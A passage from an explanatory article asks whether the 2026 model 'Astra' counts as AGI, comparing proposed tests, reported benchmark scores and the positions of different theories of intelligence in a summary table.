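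In December 2024, after a model first did well on the original ARC test, Chollet gave a stopping point for ARC Prize's new tests. He wrote that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single score can show this, but repeated failures to find such tasks would be good evidence.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that the word "general" probably rules out ever having a single decisive test (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*).

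### The AGI Society's comparison

In September 2026, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI. It found that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The proposals include the imitation game, Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the "robot student" test, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do.

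The evidence about Astra covers these tests very unevenly. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on using a computer and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. For the imitation game, the AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models, such as the one that Jones and Bergen tested. It also had only earlier GPT results for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers cannot account for. This is an odd standard now that designers cannot fully account for most of what an LLM does. An unchanged model would also go from passing to failing if researchers like Lindsey managed to explain it completely.

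The AGI Society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Shortly after Astra's release, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. If one machine proves theorems, another drives a car and a third writes good novels, we learn a lot about the state of technology, but this doesn't make any of the three generally intelligent.

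Sustained work in real jobs would test many abilities in one system, including some that nobody thought to put in an exam. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so this evidence would also fit its definition. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of such work. The nearest substitutes are the office benchmarks on which Astra was capable but unreliable. A benchmark is also weaker evidence than a year in a job, because an employee has to notice what needs doing, learn from last month's mistakes and deal with people who change their minds.

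### Which evidence matters to whom

People who disagree about what intelligence is also disagree about which results bear on it. The table compares five positions.

| Kind of evidence | Competence is enough (Legg and Hutter) | Competence must be robust (Marcus and his co-authors) | The process matters (Block, Maudlin) | Intelligence requires a living body (most enactivists, Roli and colleagues) | Only an immaterial intellect understands (Feser) |
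|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Relevant, as one environment among many | Weak, because judges are easy to fool | Weak alone, because an unintelligent process could produce it | Disputed: Froese accepts it, but others say the meaning comes from human speakers | Irrelevant, because a simulation could talk equally well |
| Exams | Relevant, but narrow | Weak, because developers can train a model for them | Weak if the model could have memorised the answers | Mostly irrelevant, because the machine has nothing at stake | Irrelevant, because a simulation could pass |
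| Unfamiliar tasks | Highly relevant, because they show range | Relevant, because they show whether skill survives a change of conditions | Relevant, because they make memorised answers less likely | Relevant to Roli and colleagues, who expect machines to fail at finding new uses for things | Irrelevant, because success would only improve the simulation |
| Sustained real work | Highly relevant, because it combines many goals | Highly relevant, because it is where they expect machines to fail | Relevant, because a bag of tricks should eventually run out | Relevant if it involves improvising in the physical world, but not proof of goals of one's own | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
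| Mechanism | Irrelevant, except as a guide to what the system will be able to do | Relevant, because it can show whether a method is general | Highly relevant, because it shows how the system produces its answers | Relevant only if it shows that the system maintains itself or has something that plays the same role | Irrelevant, because no physical process could amount to understanding |
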